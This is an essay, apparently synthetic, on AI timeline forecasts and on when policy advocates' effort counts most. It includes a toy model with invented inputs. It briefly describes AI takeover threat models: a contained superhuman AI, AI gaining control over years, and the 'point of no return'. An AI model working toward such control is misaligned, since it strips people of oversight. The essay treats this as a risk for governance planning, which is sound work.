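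Across these forecasts, the probability of arrival before 2029 ranges from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread exists because the forecasts cover different events, but the three August forecasters were predicting the same event and still ranged from 40% to 75%. Individual forecasts also move quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029, in the next presidential term, to mid-2028, in this one. By August it was November 2027.

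Other people also changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If a takeover came that soon, even the Congress that convenes in January would have little time to act.

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they don't apply if somebody does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each company to set limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but points out that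 pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in later training.

### The point of no return

People can lose their influence over AI before the systems they fear exist. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people should plan around the "point of no return", when they lose most of that influence, instead of the takeover itself.

In one of the post's examples, a company has a superhuman AI that it keeps contained because nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon release their own versions, and there isn't time to talk them out of it. AI might then take years to gain control, but it would already be too late to stop it. In another example, weaker systems make so much money that politicians can no longer slow development or keep AI out of powerful positions.

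A commenter objected that the date of the point of no return depends on what people can do, just as whether it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative to a particular group of people.

Whether politicians can act in time also depends on the tool they use. A president can sign an order in a day, but a federal bill needs about 29 months from introduction to take effect. A bill introduced in January 2027 would be in time only for AI that arrived after June 2029, and one introduced in January 2029 only for AI that arrived after June 2031.

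Applying this to Lifland's August forecast gives about a 45% chance that the automated coder arrives before June 2029, too early for any bill not yet introduced to be useful. There is only about a 10% chance that the last date for introducing a useful bill falls between January 2027 and January 2029, and about a 45% chance that it falls later. The real deadlines may be somewhat later, because an automated coder isn't itself a catastrophe.

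People who can persuade the White House or an AI company therefore have more reason to hurry than people who write bills. Congress could move faster in an emergency, but advocates can't count on that.

### Decisions after arrival

As Leicht argued, if people stayed in control after transformative AI arrived, governments would still have a lot to decide, and some of those decisions could matter more than anything a government did beforehand.

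*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the US and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The agreement would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each, it would have an 81% chance of surviving both, without counting any change of leadership in China.

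The decisive choices could therefore come before transformative AI, at the same time or many years later. A forecast of a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2029 doesn't imply a 40% chance that the decisive choices will be made before then.

### A simple model

A small model can combine the timing of those choices with the survival of policies. Let *P*(*s*) be the chance that the decisive choices fall in period *s*. Let *K*(*t*,*s*) be the share of the gains made in period *t* that survives to period *s*, which is 1 when the two periods are the same. Let *E*(*t*) be how much a unit of effort can win in period *t*. The value of effort in period *t* is then

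*V*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) × Σ *P*(*s*) × *K*(*t*,*s*),

where the sum covers period *t* and every later period. Earlier periods don't count, because a law passed in 2031 can't help with a choice somebody made in 2028.

All the inputs here are invented. Suppose the decisive choices have a 20% chance of falling in the present, a 50% chance of falling in 2029–2035 and a 30% chance of falling later. Suppose also that effort wins equally much in every period, so *E* is always 1. If 90% of gains survive each transition from one period to the next, the present scores

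0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.89,

and 2029–2035 scores

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77.

The decisive choices are much more likely to come later, but the present still scores higher because gains made now have a good chance of lasting until they are needed. If only 50% of gains survive each transition, the present scores 0.53 and 2029–2035 scores 0.65, so waiting is better. The two scores are equal when about 72% survive.

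There is a shortcut for seeing why. If *r* is the share that survives each transition and *E* is 1 throughout, then

*V*(present) = *P*(present) + *r* × *V*(2029–2035).

Acting now instead of in the next period adds the chance that the present is decisive, but loses a fraction 1 − *r* of the value of acting in the next period, where *r* is the survival rate. At 90% survival, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.077. At 50%, the gain is still 0.2, but the loss rises to 0.325.

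### Hostile governments and shorter timelines

A hostile political climate lowers the present's *E*. If 90% of gains survive, acting now is better only if it achieves at least about 86% of what the same effort would achieve after 2029. If all gains are permanent, the threshold falls to 80%. Given these probabilities, even a moderately hostile government makes waiting better. The Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027 has presumably raised *E*, which strengthens the case for acting now, though Trump's veto limits how much.

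Shorter timelines have the opposite effect. The table keeps *E* at 1 and uses three invented sets of probabilities, each covering the present, 2029–2035 and the years after.

| Chances | Gains surviving each transition | Present | 2029–2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% (short timelines) | 90% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
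| 50%, 30%, 20% (short timelines) | 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5%, 25%, 70% (long timelines) | 90% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5%, 25%, 70% (long timelines) | 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If timelines are short, acting now is better than waiting whether about 95% or only 50% of gains survive each political transition, and it would still be better if effort now achieved only 60% as much as later effort. If timelines are long, acting now is better than acting in 2029–2035 only if about 95% of gains survive each transition. If 50% survive, it is best to wait until after 2035.

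### What the model omits

The model treats every transition alike, but Freitas-Groff found that the effect of winning a referendum shrinks mostly in the early years and then hardly changes. Suppose instead that a fixed share of the gains survives the first transition and nothing is lost afterwards. With the original chances, the present then beats 2029–2035 if that share is above 60%, rather than 72% as before.

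It also ignores the option of saving resources for later. At 90% survival, 2029–2035 scores 0.77 per unit of effort and the present scores 0.89, so someone whose resources would grow by more than about 16% by then would do better to wait. A donor earning 10% a year would pass that mark in two years. An experienced official who already has the White House's attention probably wouldn't pass it, because that access could disappear in January 2029.

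Each period also has a single value of *E*, though political opportunities can come and go within months. The window Leicht expects in 2027, for example, would close more than a year before the present period ends. Effort may also achieve the most just after a frightening new model appears, which favours waiting if there is still time to pass a law.

Finally, the model treats the chances of transformative AI arriving in each period as fixed, although some people are trying to change them. An agreement to slow AI down would move decisive choices from the present into later periods, when governments might be better prepared. The model leaves out this possible benefit, so it undervalues present work on an agreement that could hold.
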